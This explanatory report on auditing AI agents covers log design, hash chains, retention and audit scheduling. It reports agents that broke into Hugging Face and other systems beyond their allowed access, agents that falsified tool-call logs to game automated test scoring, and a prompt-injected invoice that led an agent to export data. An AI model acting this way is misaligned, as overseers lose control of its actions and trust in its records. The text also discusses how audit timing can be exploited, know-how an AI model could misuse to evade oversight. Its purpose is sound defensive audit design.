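Even careful logging may not show which agent acted if several agents use the same credential. Suppose the invoice agent, a payroll agent and a reporting agent all log in with key 19. The database log then shows that key 19 was used to export the supplier table, but not which agent used it. An auditor might rule out payroll because it runs only on Fridays, or notice that the request came from the reporting agent's machine. But agents often share machines too, and an outsider with a copy of the key could have produced the same log entry.

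Many research workloads at OpenAI shared one credential for an internal server that supplies software packages. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads in July 2026.

Sharing a key also makes it harder to respond to misuse, because revoking key 19 stops all three agents. A company may hesitate to do that because of an ambiguous log line. If each agent has its own key, an auditor can at least narrow the question to whether the agent or a thief used it.

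### A hash chain over three records

An intruder who reaches the logs may change them. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with monitoring data among the attacks on applications built on language models. A hash chain can make such changes visible, but it doesn't prevent them.

A hash function turns any data into a short value, and the same data always produces the same value. In a hash chain, the logging software computes each record's hash from the record itself and the hash before it:

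$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, r_n)$$

Here $r_n$ is the new record, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash and $H$ is the hash function. Real hash functions are too complicated to work out by hand, so this example uses a toy one that adds the previous hash to the number in the record, multiplies the sum by 37 and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. On the night of the hostile invoice, the agent reads one invoice, exports 2,140 rows and sends one email.

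| Record | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Read 1 invoice | (0 + 1) × 37 = 37 | 037 |
| Export 2,140 rows | (37 + 2,140) × 37 = 80,549 | 549 |
| Send 1 email | (549 + 1) × 37 = 20,350 | 350 |

Suppose an intruder changes 2,140 to 12 so that the export looks trivial. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets (37 + 12) × 37 = 1,813, so the hash should be 813, but the log has 549. If the intruder overwrote 549 with 813, the next record would no longer match, because the email's hash should then be 118 and the log still has 350. Deleting the export record would also leave a mismatch, since the email would then need the hash 406.

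But an intruder who can rewrite one hash can probably rewrite them all. Once the intruder changes 350 to 118, the log is consistent again. The company must therefore keep a copy of the latest hash on a separate system that the intruder can't change. If that copy is 350, a log that ends in 118 is not the original. The copy also helps the auditor detect a log that somebody has cut short. If the intruder deletes the email record, the log ends in 549, which looks fine until the auditor compares it with 350.

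The outside copy protects only the records that existed when the company made it. If the company copies the hash once a day, an intruder has up to a day to alter new records. A hash is small enough to copy easily every few minutes, which shortens this period. The outside system also needs different administrators and credentials, or one stolen password may give an intruder access to both systems.

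The toy function is weak because an export of 3,140 rows would also give 549. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash.

Even a perfect hash function can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. If the export never entered the log, the chain would run from 037 straight to 406, the company would copy 406 to the outside system, and every check would pass.

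### Gaps and sequence numbers

Sequence numbers can reveal some missing records that a hash chain can't. The gateway numbers each call in order and logs the attempt before forwarding the call, then adds a second entry with the result when the response arrives. If the log has calls 613 and 615 but not 614, a record was removed or never stored. An attempt with no result suggests a crash or a lost connection.

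Numbering alone can't reveal records missing from the end, because a log that stops at 614 looks complete. The gateway should therefore end every run with a total, such as "run finished, 1,012 calls", and write "run finished, 0 calls" on nights with no invoices. If the closing entry is missing, the auditor knows something is wrong. OpenAI's customers had no such marker when OpenAI dropped some of their audit-log events after the faulty migration in November 2025.

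A gap does not prove tampering, though, because some databases skip a number whenever a transaction fails. Auditors therefore need to know how often gaps occur in normal operation. A call that bypasses the gateway never receives a number, so it leaves no gap and only the database log would show it.

### Lost and false records in the Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, which include the model's reasoning. Most were missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset, and an unknown share had ended early.

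The investigators estimated how much was missing by comparing two of the layers. They drew 100 random messages from the server the agents had used to communicate, then searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on that server.

The invoice company could run the same test by picking 100 entries at random from the database log and looking for them in the trace. If it finds 92, the trace probably contains between 85% and 96% of the agent's database calls. The other eight are worth investigating, because any of them could have come from somebody else using the agent's key.

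Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI had failed to preserve about 10% of the logs. The question is fair, but its wording suggests more than the investigators found. Resetting an environment can erase records without anyone choosing to delete them, so the missing logs alone are not evidence of carelessness or concealment.

The transcripts also had only approximate start and end times, with no time for each action. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They would not have needed to do this if the software had stored the time of each call in the transcript.

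False records are more worrying than lost ones. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified the record of some tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they could not rule out subtler falsification. They also could not rule out that agents later succeeded in editing records, because the agents broke into more of OpenAI's systems after the period they studied.

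OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record from the one the investigators received. In both accounts, the agents were trying to fool the automated scoring of their tests. In a letter to OpenAI, the US congressman Greg Casar writes that agents attempted to alter logs "to avoid detection". Readers could easily take this to mean detection by staff, but OpenAI found little evidence that the agents were trying to avoid that.

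A hash chain would not have exposed these false entries, because it preserves whatever the logging software first writes. A record that the agent cannot influence, such as the log of the system that received the call, is better protection. A company can also send traces directly to a separate store where the agent's credentials permit adding records but not changing or deleting them. This would not correct records that were false on arrival, but it would prevent anyone from using the agent's access to alter or delete them later.

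Outsiders usually can't see the logs. Casar (2026) had asked OpenAI to release them, and complains that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" is no substitute for public release. A company may have good reasons to keep logs private, since they can contain other people's data and working credentials. It could still regularly deposit the latest hash with an independent party. A court or regulator that later obtained the logs could then check that nobody had altered them since the deposit, but it would still have to trust the company that they were complete and accurate to begin with.

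### How long to keep the logs

A log is useless for finding misuse if the organisation deletes it before anyone suspects a problem. If OpenAI had kept its training and evaluation records for only 30 days, it would have deleted those from the Medicare breach on 18 July, 25 days before its security team was documenting the incident. With a 90-day limit, Services Australia would have deleted its own logs from the day of the breach about five days after reading OpenAI's email.

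The retention period should therefore exceed the longest delay the company thinks plausible, plus the time it needs to investigate. It has to apply to all three layers. If the company keeps traces for a year but database logs for a month, an auditor can compare them for only a month. The period also has to apply to the records needed to interpret the logs, such as old task schedules, past versions of the access policy and the list of who held which key.

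Storage is a constraint for large AI developers. *When AI Agents Go Rogue, the Logs Become Evidence* (Losey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved more than seven billion logs. The invoice agent needs far less space. At roughly a kilobyte per record, 1,000 calls a night come to about 260 megabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. The invoices and the full text of the agent's reasoning take more room.

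The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require both the provider and the organisation using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The later one is for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An agent that matches invoices probably falls under neither category, so the company has to choose its own period.

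Six months is a reasonable minimum for keeping logs, but it can be too short. OpenAI's review of old agent tests goes back to November 2025, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost those from November by the end of May. Longer retention also helps auditors review rarely used access, since they can't tell from a six-month log that a key has been idle for seven months.

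### Privacy and secrets

The longer a company keeps detailed logs, the more harm a leak can do. The invoice agent's records name the clerk and may contain suppliers' bank details. If the company logs full content, they also contain whatever the agent read in the purchasing manager's mailbox. EU data-protection law requires a company to keep personal data no longer than its purpose requires, and the AI Act's six-month rule explicitly makes an exception where data-protection law says otherwise. Possible future use is therefore a weak reason to keep everything for ten years.

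Secrets need stricter treatment than personal data, because no audit needs them. The logging software should remove passwords, keys and tokens before it writes a record. If it removes them later, copies may already be in backups. Automatic removal will miss some secrets, particularly those in free text, so the company should still restrict who can read the logs.

For other content, the company has to decide field by field. If it hides email recipients, an auditor can't see that the supplier table went to a stranger. But the auditor rarely needs the full text of every invoice; a document identifier and a hash are usually enough. One workable compromise is to keep the short call records for a year or more and the full content for a few months, and to let fewer people read the content.

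The company can delete content early, such as an invoice's text, without breaking the hash chain if the call record contains a hash of the content instead of the content itself and the chain is built only from call records. A plain hash of something short, like a phone number, is risky because anyone who sees it can hash every possible number until one matches. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the content before hashing, store that value with the content, and delete both together.

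## How often should an agent's logs be audited?

Even with good records, how soon an auditor finds misuse depends largely on the audit interval, the time between log audits of the same agent or credential. Organisations can make an initial estimate of a suitable interval with a short calculation, although most have to guess some of the figures.

### How the interval sets the lag

Suppose the invoice company audits its agent's logs every *T* days. An outsider starts using the agent's key at a random moment and continues until caught. If audits never miss anything, the next one ends the misuse. The wait for that audit is equally likely to be any length from zero to *T* days, so the expected detection lag is *T*/2, or 15 days if audits are 30 days apart.

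Real audits do miss things. Let *p* be the probability that an audit finds misuse that is there, and suppose that each audit has the same chance whatever earlier ones missed. Finding the misuse then takes 1/*p* audits on average. The wait for the first averages *T*/2, and each further audit adds a full interval:

$$\text{expected lag} = \frac{T}{2} + \left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)T = T\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

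With *T* = 30 days and *p* = 0.5, the expected lag is 45 days, three times the 15-day lag of a perfect monthly audit, because each miss adds a month. Auditing more often can make up for a lower chance of success. At *p* = 0.5, a weekly audit has an expected lag of 10.5 days, which is shorter than that of the perfect monthly audit.

The assumption that each audit has an independent chance of catching misuse is optimistic. An auditor who checks only logins will miss the agent's search of the manager's mailbox in October and again in November. Suppose the audits always catch half of all misuse and can never catch the other half. The average *p* is 0.5, but the lag is 15 days for the first half and unlimited for the second. More frequent audits won't help detect the second half.

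The formula also applies only to ongoing misuse. The hostile invoice caused a single export one night. If the audit covering that night misses it, the next audit will cover newer records, and the export will go unnoticed unless someone searches the old logs. Someone who knows the audit dates can also choose a better time for misuse than a random one, which is a reason to vary the dates.

### The cheapest interval

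More frequent audits cost more but cut the harm from misuse. Let *c* be the cost of one audit, *r* the rate at which new cases of misuse start, and *h* the harm that a case does per day until someone finds it. With a perfect audit, the average cost per day is

$$C(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{rhT}{2}$$

The first term is spending on audits, and the second is the expected harm. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2, equals zero, which gives

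$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{rh}}$$

If an audit costs $500, misuse occurs twice a year and each case causes $1,000 of harm a day, then *r* is 2/365 per day and the cheapest interval between audits is about 13.5 days. The company would spend about $13,500 a year on audits and expect to lose the same amount to misuse.

For an imperfect audit, the longer expected lag replaces *T*/2:

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{c}{rh\left(\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

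At *p* = 0.5, the cheapest interval between audits falls to about 8 days, and the total yearly cost rises from about $27,000 to about $47,000. On these figures, the company could pay up to $1,500 for each audit that never misses and be no worse off than with a $500 audit that misses half the time.

### Inputs that organisations rarely know

The cost of an audit is the easiest input to find, but it is also easy to overstate. Reading every record takes the same number of hours a year whether the audits are weekly or monthly, so the formula should include only the cost that each extra audit adds, such as fetching the logs and collecting the task schedules. If $400 of the $500 pays for reading, *c* is $100 and the cheapest interval drops from 13.5 days to about 6.

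The rate of misuse is much harder to estimate. A company that has never found misuse may have had none, or its audits may have missed it. *p* is just as uncertain unless the company has tested its audits on known cases.

Harm per day, *h*, is perhaps the least reliable estimate. The intruder who stole METR's key used about $29,000 of model credits a day. With that figure for *h* and the other inputs unchanged, a perfect audit should happen every two and a half days. But METR could hardly have predicted the figure before the theft.

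Because the formula takes a square root, an error in the harm estimate causes a proportionally smaller error in the audit interval. If the true harm is four times the estimate, the chosen interval is twice as long as it should be, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. If the true harm is 100 times the estimate, the interval is ten times too long, and the total cost is about five times the minimum.

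A company unsure how much harm misuse would cause should use the probability-weighted average, which can be far above the most likely value. If there is a 90% chance that misuse would cost $1,000 a day and a 10% chance that it would cost $29,000, the average is $3,800 a day, and the cheapest interval for a perfect audit is about a week.

### When logs arrive late

If a system delivers its logs *d* days late, the expected lag between misuse and detection grows by *d* days, because an auditor can't read records that haven't arrived. A mail provider that delivers its logs one day late would raise the lag of a perfect monthly audit from 15 days to 16, which hardly matters, but it would triple the lag of a perfect daily audit, from half a day to a day and a half. A company that wants to audit more often than its logs arrive should therefore speed up delivery first.

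An audit can also miss late records altogether. Suppose each audit covers the records dated the previous day. If the record of a Monday export arrives on Wednesday, Tuesday's audit runs too early to include it, and Wednesday's covers only records dated Tuesday. The auditor can avoid this by selecting records by arrival time. The log store must then keep both the event time and the arrival time for each record, and the difference between them also shows how late each system's records usually arrive.

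A nightly comparison of the trace with the gateway and database logs should wait until all three have arrived. If it starts before the database log arrives, every call will seem to be missing from that log. Checks that need only the trace can run straight away.

### Tiers by reach and reversibility

Few companies will estimate *r* and *h* separately for every agent. They can instead sort agents into tiers by how much each agent can access and how easily someone could undo its actions. The intervals below are judgements guided by the formula.

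| Worst action the access permits | Example | Log audit | Live control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading material of little value, or changes that staff can undo in minutes | An agent that answers questions from the staff handbook | Monthly | None beyond ordinary access control |
| Changing records that one department can restore | An agent that only marks invoices as matched | Weekly | Alerts for unusual volume |
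| Sending out confidential data, moving money, deleting data or issuing credentials | An agent that can export the supplier table and email it | Daily, by software, with a person reading the flags | Block the action until someone approves it |

The tier should depend on the worst thing the credential permits, because a thief isn't limited to the agent's usual work. The invoice agent usually marks invoices at night, but it can also export a table and email strangers, so it belongs in the top tier. The company could move it to a lower tier by granting the export permission only in the week when the tax adviser needs the file, and by restricting its mail access to sending the summary to the clerk.

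"Read-only" access is a poor reason to put an agent in the bottom tier, because reading can be as irreversible as deletion. Once an outsider has read a table of bank details, the company can't undo the disclosure the way it can restore a deleted table from a backup.

Suppose an audit costs $500 and catches all ongoing misuse, and misuse occurs twice a year. Monthly audits are then cheapest overall if each case costs about $200 a day, and weekly audits if it costs about $3,700. Daily audits make sense only if a case costs about $182,500 a day. If software does the daily check for $5, that figure falls to about $1,800, so for most companies daily audits make sense only if they are automated.

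### What the standards require

NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, lets each organisation decide how often to audit. Its control AU-6 requires the organisation to review audit records for unusual activity, but leaves it to set the frequency and define what counts as unusual. The current text, as reproduced in FedRAMP's *Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*, also requires the organisation to adjust the level of review when credible information shows a change in risk. News that attackers are collecting keys like the invoice agent's would be a good reason for an extra audit.

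FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, requires audit records to be reviewed "at least weekly", according to myctrl.tools' *AU-6 Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting*. A perfect weekly audit would detect continuing misuse 3.5 days after it began, on average.

The payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, is stricter. Requirement 10.4.1 requires a review at least once a day of all security events and of the logs from every system that handles card data, every critical system, and every system that performs security functions, such as authentication servers (WithPCI, *10.4.1 The following audit logs are reviewed at least once daily*). An agent that reads card numbers would therefore need its logs reviewed daily.

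For other systems the standard covers, the business sets the review frequency through a documented risk analysis. The PCI Security Standards Council gives stock-control systems and print servers as possible examples. The analysis has been mandatory since 31 March 2025, according to WithPCI's *10.4.2.1 Frequency of periodic log reviews is defined in targeted risk analysis*. The cost formula could be part of it if the business records how it guessed the inputs.

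AWS's guidance for agents includes a weekly review of permissions, but that review doesn't set an interval for log audits. The guidance's risk categories are still worth using to schedule them. AWS advises against reviewing every agent at the same frequency, and it considers an agent high-risk if it has broad permissions, can write to production data or has tools that can make changes.

None of these rules sets a minimum value for *p*. Two reviewers with the same daily audit interval could have very different detection lags if one skims the logs and the other compares them with the task schedule.

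### Five minutes to a key store

In November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* described attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for application credentials left there by mistake. In one case, an agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for keys and passwords, five minutes after its search began. This timing comes from GitGuardian's sponsored article in Help Net Security, *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*.

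The victim had less than five minutes, because its own logs could show nothing until the agent signed in. The sign-in looked normal. The clearest warning may have been some failed requests to the key store, which came about 28 seconds before the agent succeeded.

Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) rightly stresses that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. GitGuardian attributes the case to ARTEX, an open-source tool whose AI agents carry out security tests largely on their own, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general. The audit interval would not stop the attack in either case.

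Other attacks have been nearly as fast. At an internet provider, attackers queried customer records seven minutes after the first activity Microsoft detected, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data in Minutes*. Microsoft believes an AI tool helped but has not established that it worked alone. A group Microsoft calls Storm-0940 gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing its target, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Muncaster's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (2026) describes a case from the security firm Sygnia in which a lone attacker using AI took 72 hours to carry out an intrusion that would once have taken weeks.

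If audits happen at regular intervals and the misuse starts at a random time, the chance that an audit happens during the misuse is the duration of the misuse divided by the audit interval, up to 100%. In the table, logs are assumed to arrive without delay.

| Case | Duration | Daily audit | Weekly audit | Audit every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key store | 5 minutes | 0.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
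| Storm-0940 | 3 hours | 13% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Sygnia's case | 72 hours | 100% | 43% | 10% |
| METR's stolen key | About 3 weeks | 100% | 100% | 70% |

A daily audit would have helped in the two slower cases but hardly at all in the two faster ones. To be sure of an audit during a five-minute theft, a company would need 288 audits a day, which would cost $144,000 at $500 each. Software could run them for far less, but checking every five minutes is effectively live alerting. Even an immediate alert helps only if someone reads it and acts in time, so software has to stop a theft that fast.

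### Harms that need live blocking

Live blocking is worth the effort when an action does immediate, serious harm that nobody can undo, as with large payments, permanent deletion, bulk exports of confidential data and the creation of new credentials.

An attack on a company's Azure systems illustrates the need for frequent audits. The attacker, whom Microsoft calls Storm-3168, used one service account to explore the systems for about 15.5 hours and another to carry out the main deletions in about seven minutes. The second account made more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts, most of which succeeded. Resource locks and deletion protection, a less demanding alternative to frequent audits, blocked some of the attacker's operations, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities*.

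If the exploration came first, a daily audit would have had roughly a 65% chance of taking place during it. That chance is worth having, but a lock provides protection at all times. Some systems also keep deleted data for a set period and can restore it during that time. If the period is 30 days, a weekly audit could find the deletion in time to restore the data.

A later audit is still useful after a five-minute theft. The company needs to know which secrets the intruder read so that it can replace them. GitGuardian also recommends checking the logs for new keys, accounts and permissions that the intruder created with the stolen identity. This kind of attack is usually easy to find afterwards. Help Net Security reports that, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the tools used in such attacks "trade stealth for speed", though the centre warns that future ones may be quieter.

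Audits also matter after a short theft, because each key taken from a key store may keep working for months. The lag formula then applies to every stolen key. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, attackers' agents stole keys to AI models and pooled them to pay for further thefts. If attackers used an owner's key throughout that period, weekly audits would have given the owner four or five chances to notice.

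## Should audits be staggered or unpredictable?

A company with several agents can audit all their logs on one date or stagger the audits by spreading them over the audit interval. Staggering requires no more audits in total and can uncover some kinds of misuse much sooner.

### Ten agents and one stolen key

Suppose ten agents share a credential, and an outsider steals it and keeps using it. The company audits each agent every 30 days, and any one of those audits would reveal the theft. If all ten audits happen on the same day, the expected lag between theft and detection is 15 days, half the interval. If the company spaces them evenly, an audit happens every three days and the expected lag falls to 1.5 days. For *n* agents, each audited every *T* days on an evenly spaced schedule, the expected lag is *T*/(2*n*) days.

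The spacing doesn't have to be exact. If the company picks each agent's date at random and then keeps to it, the expected lag is 30/11, or about 2.7 days.

The assumption that any audit would reveal the theft holds only if every audit is thorough. The thief's calls appear in no agent's trace, so the auditor has to list every use of the shared key in the database log and rule out all ten agents as the source of a call. Software that can do this every three days can probably do it every day, which would be better.

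Staggering also doesn't speed up the detection of misuse that involves a single agent. The evidence of the hostile invoice is in the invoice agent's records, so an audit of the payroll agent three days later won't find it. The expected lag for the invoice agent is still 15 days.

Staggering audits has a smaller advantage when an audit can miss a stolen key. Suppose each audit has an independent 50% chance of detecting the key. Ten audits on the same day will almost certainly detect it, so the expected lag stays at about 15 days. With staggered audits, the expected lag is 4.5 days, which is about three times as fast, compared with ten times as fast if audits never miss.

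Staggering audits also has drawbacks. An auditor who fetches logs and task schedules ten times a month does more preparation than one who fetches them once. A more serious problem is that some patterns are visible only across agents. An outsider could copy the whole 2,140-row supplier table by exporting 214 rows through each of ten agents. Each export might pass as routine, and an auditor would have to compare all ten agents' records for the same period to see the pattern. Similarly, the agents that broke into Hugging Face communicated through a shared server, so one agent's transcript would probably have shown only part of what happened.

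### A four-week calendar

The company can stagger its audits and still hold a joint review. This calendar is for ten agents that each need an audit every four weeks. Five use key A and five use key B.

| Week | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Friday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 (A) | | Agent 2 (B) | | Agent 3 (A) |
| 2 | | Agent 4 (B) | | Agent 5 (A) | |
| 3 | Agent 6 (B) | | Agent 7 (A) | | Agent 8 (B) |
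| 4 | | Agent 9 (A) | | Agent 10 (B) | Joint review of all ten |

If all ten agents shared one key, this calendar would give an expected lag of about 1.6 days. Perfectly even spacing would give 1.4 days, so keeping weekends free adds only about four hours.

The order of the agents matters more. Because the two keys alternate, the expected lag for the theft of either key is 2.9 days. If the company audited all the key A agents in the first two weeks and all the key B agents in the last two, the expected lag would be 6.3 days, because each key would then go 18 days without an audit.

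The joint review covers the same four weeks for every agent. It checks for patterns the separate audits can't show, such as small exports that add up to a large total, or several agents contacting the same unfamiliar address. It doesn't need to repeat the ten audits.

### Does surprise help when the log is still there?

There is good evidence that unannounced inspections work. Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) describes an experiment with the national fish service covering 70 municipalities. Some markets were inspected on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and the frequency of inspections also varied at random. The researchers then sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

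Many vendors hid the fish, or kept it on ice and claimed they had bought it legally in August. Predictable visits were ineffective. Making visits more frequent backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster. Unpredictable, less frequent visits greatly reduced sales, even after counting the hidden fish.

A log audit covers everything since the last one, whereas a market inspector sees only what is on the stall that day. An export on 3 October is just as visible in the logs on 30 October as it was the next morning. Stopping before the auditor arrives therefore doesn't hide earlier misuse, as long as the logs survive intact.

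Much of the theory of inspection rests on the same assumption as the fish market example. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and someone who may break the rules. According to *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), it typically has a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with calculated probabilities. In a classic version by Dresher, which *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises, the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods and catches a violation only by visiting in the period when it happens.

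Suppose an inspector makes one visit in four weeks and picks the week at random. A violator who can count visits waits for the inspector to leave, then breaks the rules the following week. If nobody has come by the end of week three, the visit must be in week four, so the violator does nothing. This plan works three times out of four, and the violator never gets caught. The plan fails against log audits because the next audit will include the week of the violation.

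The vendors in Chile learned how the inspectors worked as well as when they came, and that lesson may still apply here. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak cite Okat's prediction that people who repeatedly face the same audit method learn to exploit its weaknesses. An auditor who always checks exports and never mailboxes leaves the same gap on any date, so varying what the audits examine is probably more useful than varying when they happen.

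### Fixed, random and partly random dates

The simplest way to make audits unpredictable is a Poisson schedule, which gives every day the same chance of an audit, whatever happened before. The table compares it with a fixed interval and with a compromise, in which the company waits 20 days after each audit and then adds a random delay averaging 10 days. All three schedules average 30 days between audits. The comparison is for ongoing misuse that any audit would detect.

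| Schedule | Expected lag if misuse starts at a random moment | Expected lag if misuse starts just after an audit | Share of gaps longer than 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed interval | 15 days | 30 days | None |
| 20 days plus a random delay | 16.7 days | 30 days | 1.8% |
| Fully random (Poisson) | 30 days | 30 days | 13.5% |

If audits happen at a fixed interval *T*, a misuser who doesn't know the dates goes undetected for *T*/2 on average, while one who knows them can start just after an audit and last *T*. A Poisson schedule with the same average interval removes the advantage of knowing the dates, but every misuser then lasts *T* on average. About 13.5% of the gaps between audits are longer than 2*T*, and a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the average wait is *T* instead of *T*/2.

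Fully random dates are therefore a poor choice for audits of stored logs. A fixed interval is at least as good in both columns, and keeping the dates private gets the company the 15-day figure. Adding a little randomness has little downside and offers some protection if a date leaks, since somebody who learns one date from a fixed schedule knows all the later ones. An agent that can search the office mail might come across the audit calendar, so the calendar is best kept where agents can't read it.

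Companies that want random audit dates should set a maximum gap between audits. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) describes an example inspection plan with five inspectors and an average of one inspection every five days. Software accepts a plan only if the gaps between inspections at each site pass a statistical test for resembling a Poisson schedule. The example also sets a maximum interval between consecutive inspections.

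### When the timing does matter

Keeping audit dates secret helps when an audit checks only the current state of a system. Suppose an auditor lists the existing accounts once a month, and an intruder needs an extra account for five days. An intruder who knows the dates can create and delete the account between two audits with no risk of it being listed. If the dates are secret, the chance of an audit during those five days is 17%. A log of account creation would work better than either known or secret dates, because the next audit would find the account however briefly it existed.

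Short retention causes a similar problem. If a company deletes its logs after 14 days and audits every 30, each audit covers only the last 14 days and misses the 16 days before that. A misuser who knows the audit dates can act in those 16 days. If the dates are secret, an act at a random moment has a 47% chance of still being in the logs at the next audit, compared with 37% if the dates are fully random.

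The solution is to keep logs for longer than the interval between audits. If that interval is fixed, the record of every act will still exist at the next audit. No retention period can guarantee this under a Poisson schedule. If audits happen every 30 days on average, they would miss 13.5% of single acts even with logs kept for 60 days.

Another argument for surprise audits is that they deter misuse. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied a regulator who pays to inspect a firm whose quality depends partly on its effort. Inspections on fixed dates are best if the regulator mainly wants information, while random inspections at a constant rate are best if it mainly wants the firm to try harder. When both matter, the best policy leaves each firm uninspected for a fixed period, then inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times.

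A log audit is mostly a search for information, which favours fixed dates. It can also deter people, such as the colleague who used the leftover key, and deterrence is the reason for random timing. But inspections in the model reveal only the firm's current quality, so a firm can slack off after one inspection and recover before the next. The colleague can't do that, because the use of the key stays in the log. Random timing also isn't always the better deterrent. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021) found in *Relational enforcement* that regular inspections achieve maximum compliance in a model where the inspected party can report its own violations.

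### Replacing keys at unpredictable times

Unpredictable timing is more useful for replacing keys than for reading logs. The main theoretical support comes from *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013), which models an attacker and a defender competing for a resource such as a secret key. Either player can move at any time. A move takes control of the resource and reveals who held it just before, but players otherwise can't see each other's moves. A player's score is the share of time it controls the resource minus the penalty for its moves, averaged over time.

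Van Dijk and colleagues proved that a fixed interval with a random starting point beats any other schedule with the same average rate and gaps drawn independently from one distribution. This holds if the attacker uses a schedule of the same general kind and gets no feedback during the game.

A fixed schedule fails badly if the attacker learns when the defender last moved. A thief can learn this by trying a stolen key and seeing that it no longer works. If the company replaces the key every 30 days, the thief can steal each new one straight after the change and have access nearly all the time. With a Poisson schedule, knowing the date of the last change doesn't help the thief predict the next one, and van Dijk and colleagues proved that the attacker then does best by ignoring that date.

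In simulations, a fixed wait followed by a random delay raised the defender's benefit by between 15% and 140% compared with a Poisson schedule. When a move cost the attacker twice as much as the defender, for example, the benefit rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

Replacing keys often enough can remove the incentive to steal them, even if the thief knows the schedule. For example, if stealing a key costs the thief as much as five days' use is worth, replacing it every four days makes the theft unprofitable. This is practical only where replacement is cheap and automatic.

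Van Dijk and colleagues list cloud auditing among the possible applications of FlipIt, but the audits they have in mind force a provider back into compliance. Reading a log doesn't lock anyone out. It shows past activity, which a move in FlipIt doesn't, and gives the thief no sign that the log has been read. An outsider is therefore closer to the attacker without feedback, against whom a fixed interval works well, but an insider may not be. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), which extends the game to insiders, keeps the fixed interval with a random start, but an insider who learns the date of the first audit can work out the rest.

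### Reading only some of the sessions

Many companies can't afford to have a person read every session, meaning one run of an agent from start to finish. If an auditor reviews a randomly chosen share *f* of sessions and misuse is spread over *k* of them, the chance of reviewing at least one bad session is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k$$

The coding assistant that exposed passwords did so in ten sessions, so a 5% sample (*f* = 5%) would have had a 40% chance of including at least one of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor would have had to read about a quarter of all sessions. If the misuse had been spread over 60 sessions, a 5% sample would have been enough to reach 95%.

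The formula holds only if the auditor always recognises misuse in the sessions they review. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, sampling 5% of sessions catches 22% of cases spread over 10 sessions and 78% of those spread over 60. A single bad session, like the one with the hostile invoice, has at most a 5% chance of being caught, so sampling cannot replace automated checks of every session.

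A company can do better by sampling risky sessions more heavily. Suppose a customer-service agent has 2,000 sessions a month, and in 100 of them it exports data or sends email outside the company. An auditor with time to read 100 sessions could read 50 of these risky ones and 50 chosen at random from the other 1,900.

| How the auditor uses 100 reviews | Misuse in 10 risky sessions | Misuse in 10 ordinary sessions |
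|---|---|---|
| All at random | 40% | 40% |
| Half on risky sessions, half on the rest | 99.9% | 23% |
| All on risky sessions | 100% | 0% |

Splitting the reviews lowers the chance of catching misuse in ordinary sessions but makes catching it in risky ones nearly certain. Reading only risky sessions gives almost the same result in the middle column, but anyone who knows the rule can keep their misuse to ordinary sessions. The randomly chosen reviews also provide a fairly weak check on whether the company has judged correctly which sessions are risky. If the auditor finds no misuse in 50 ordinary sessions, the true share with misuse could still be as high as 6%, or about 110 sessions a month.

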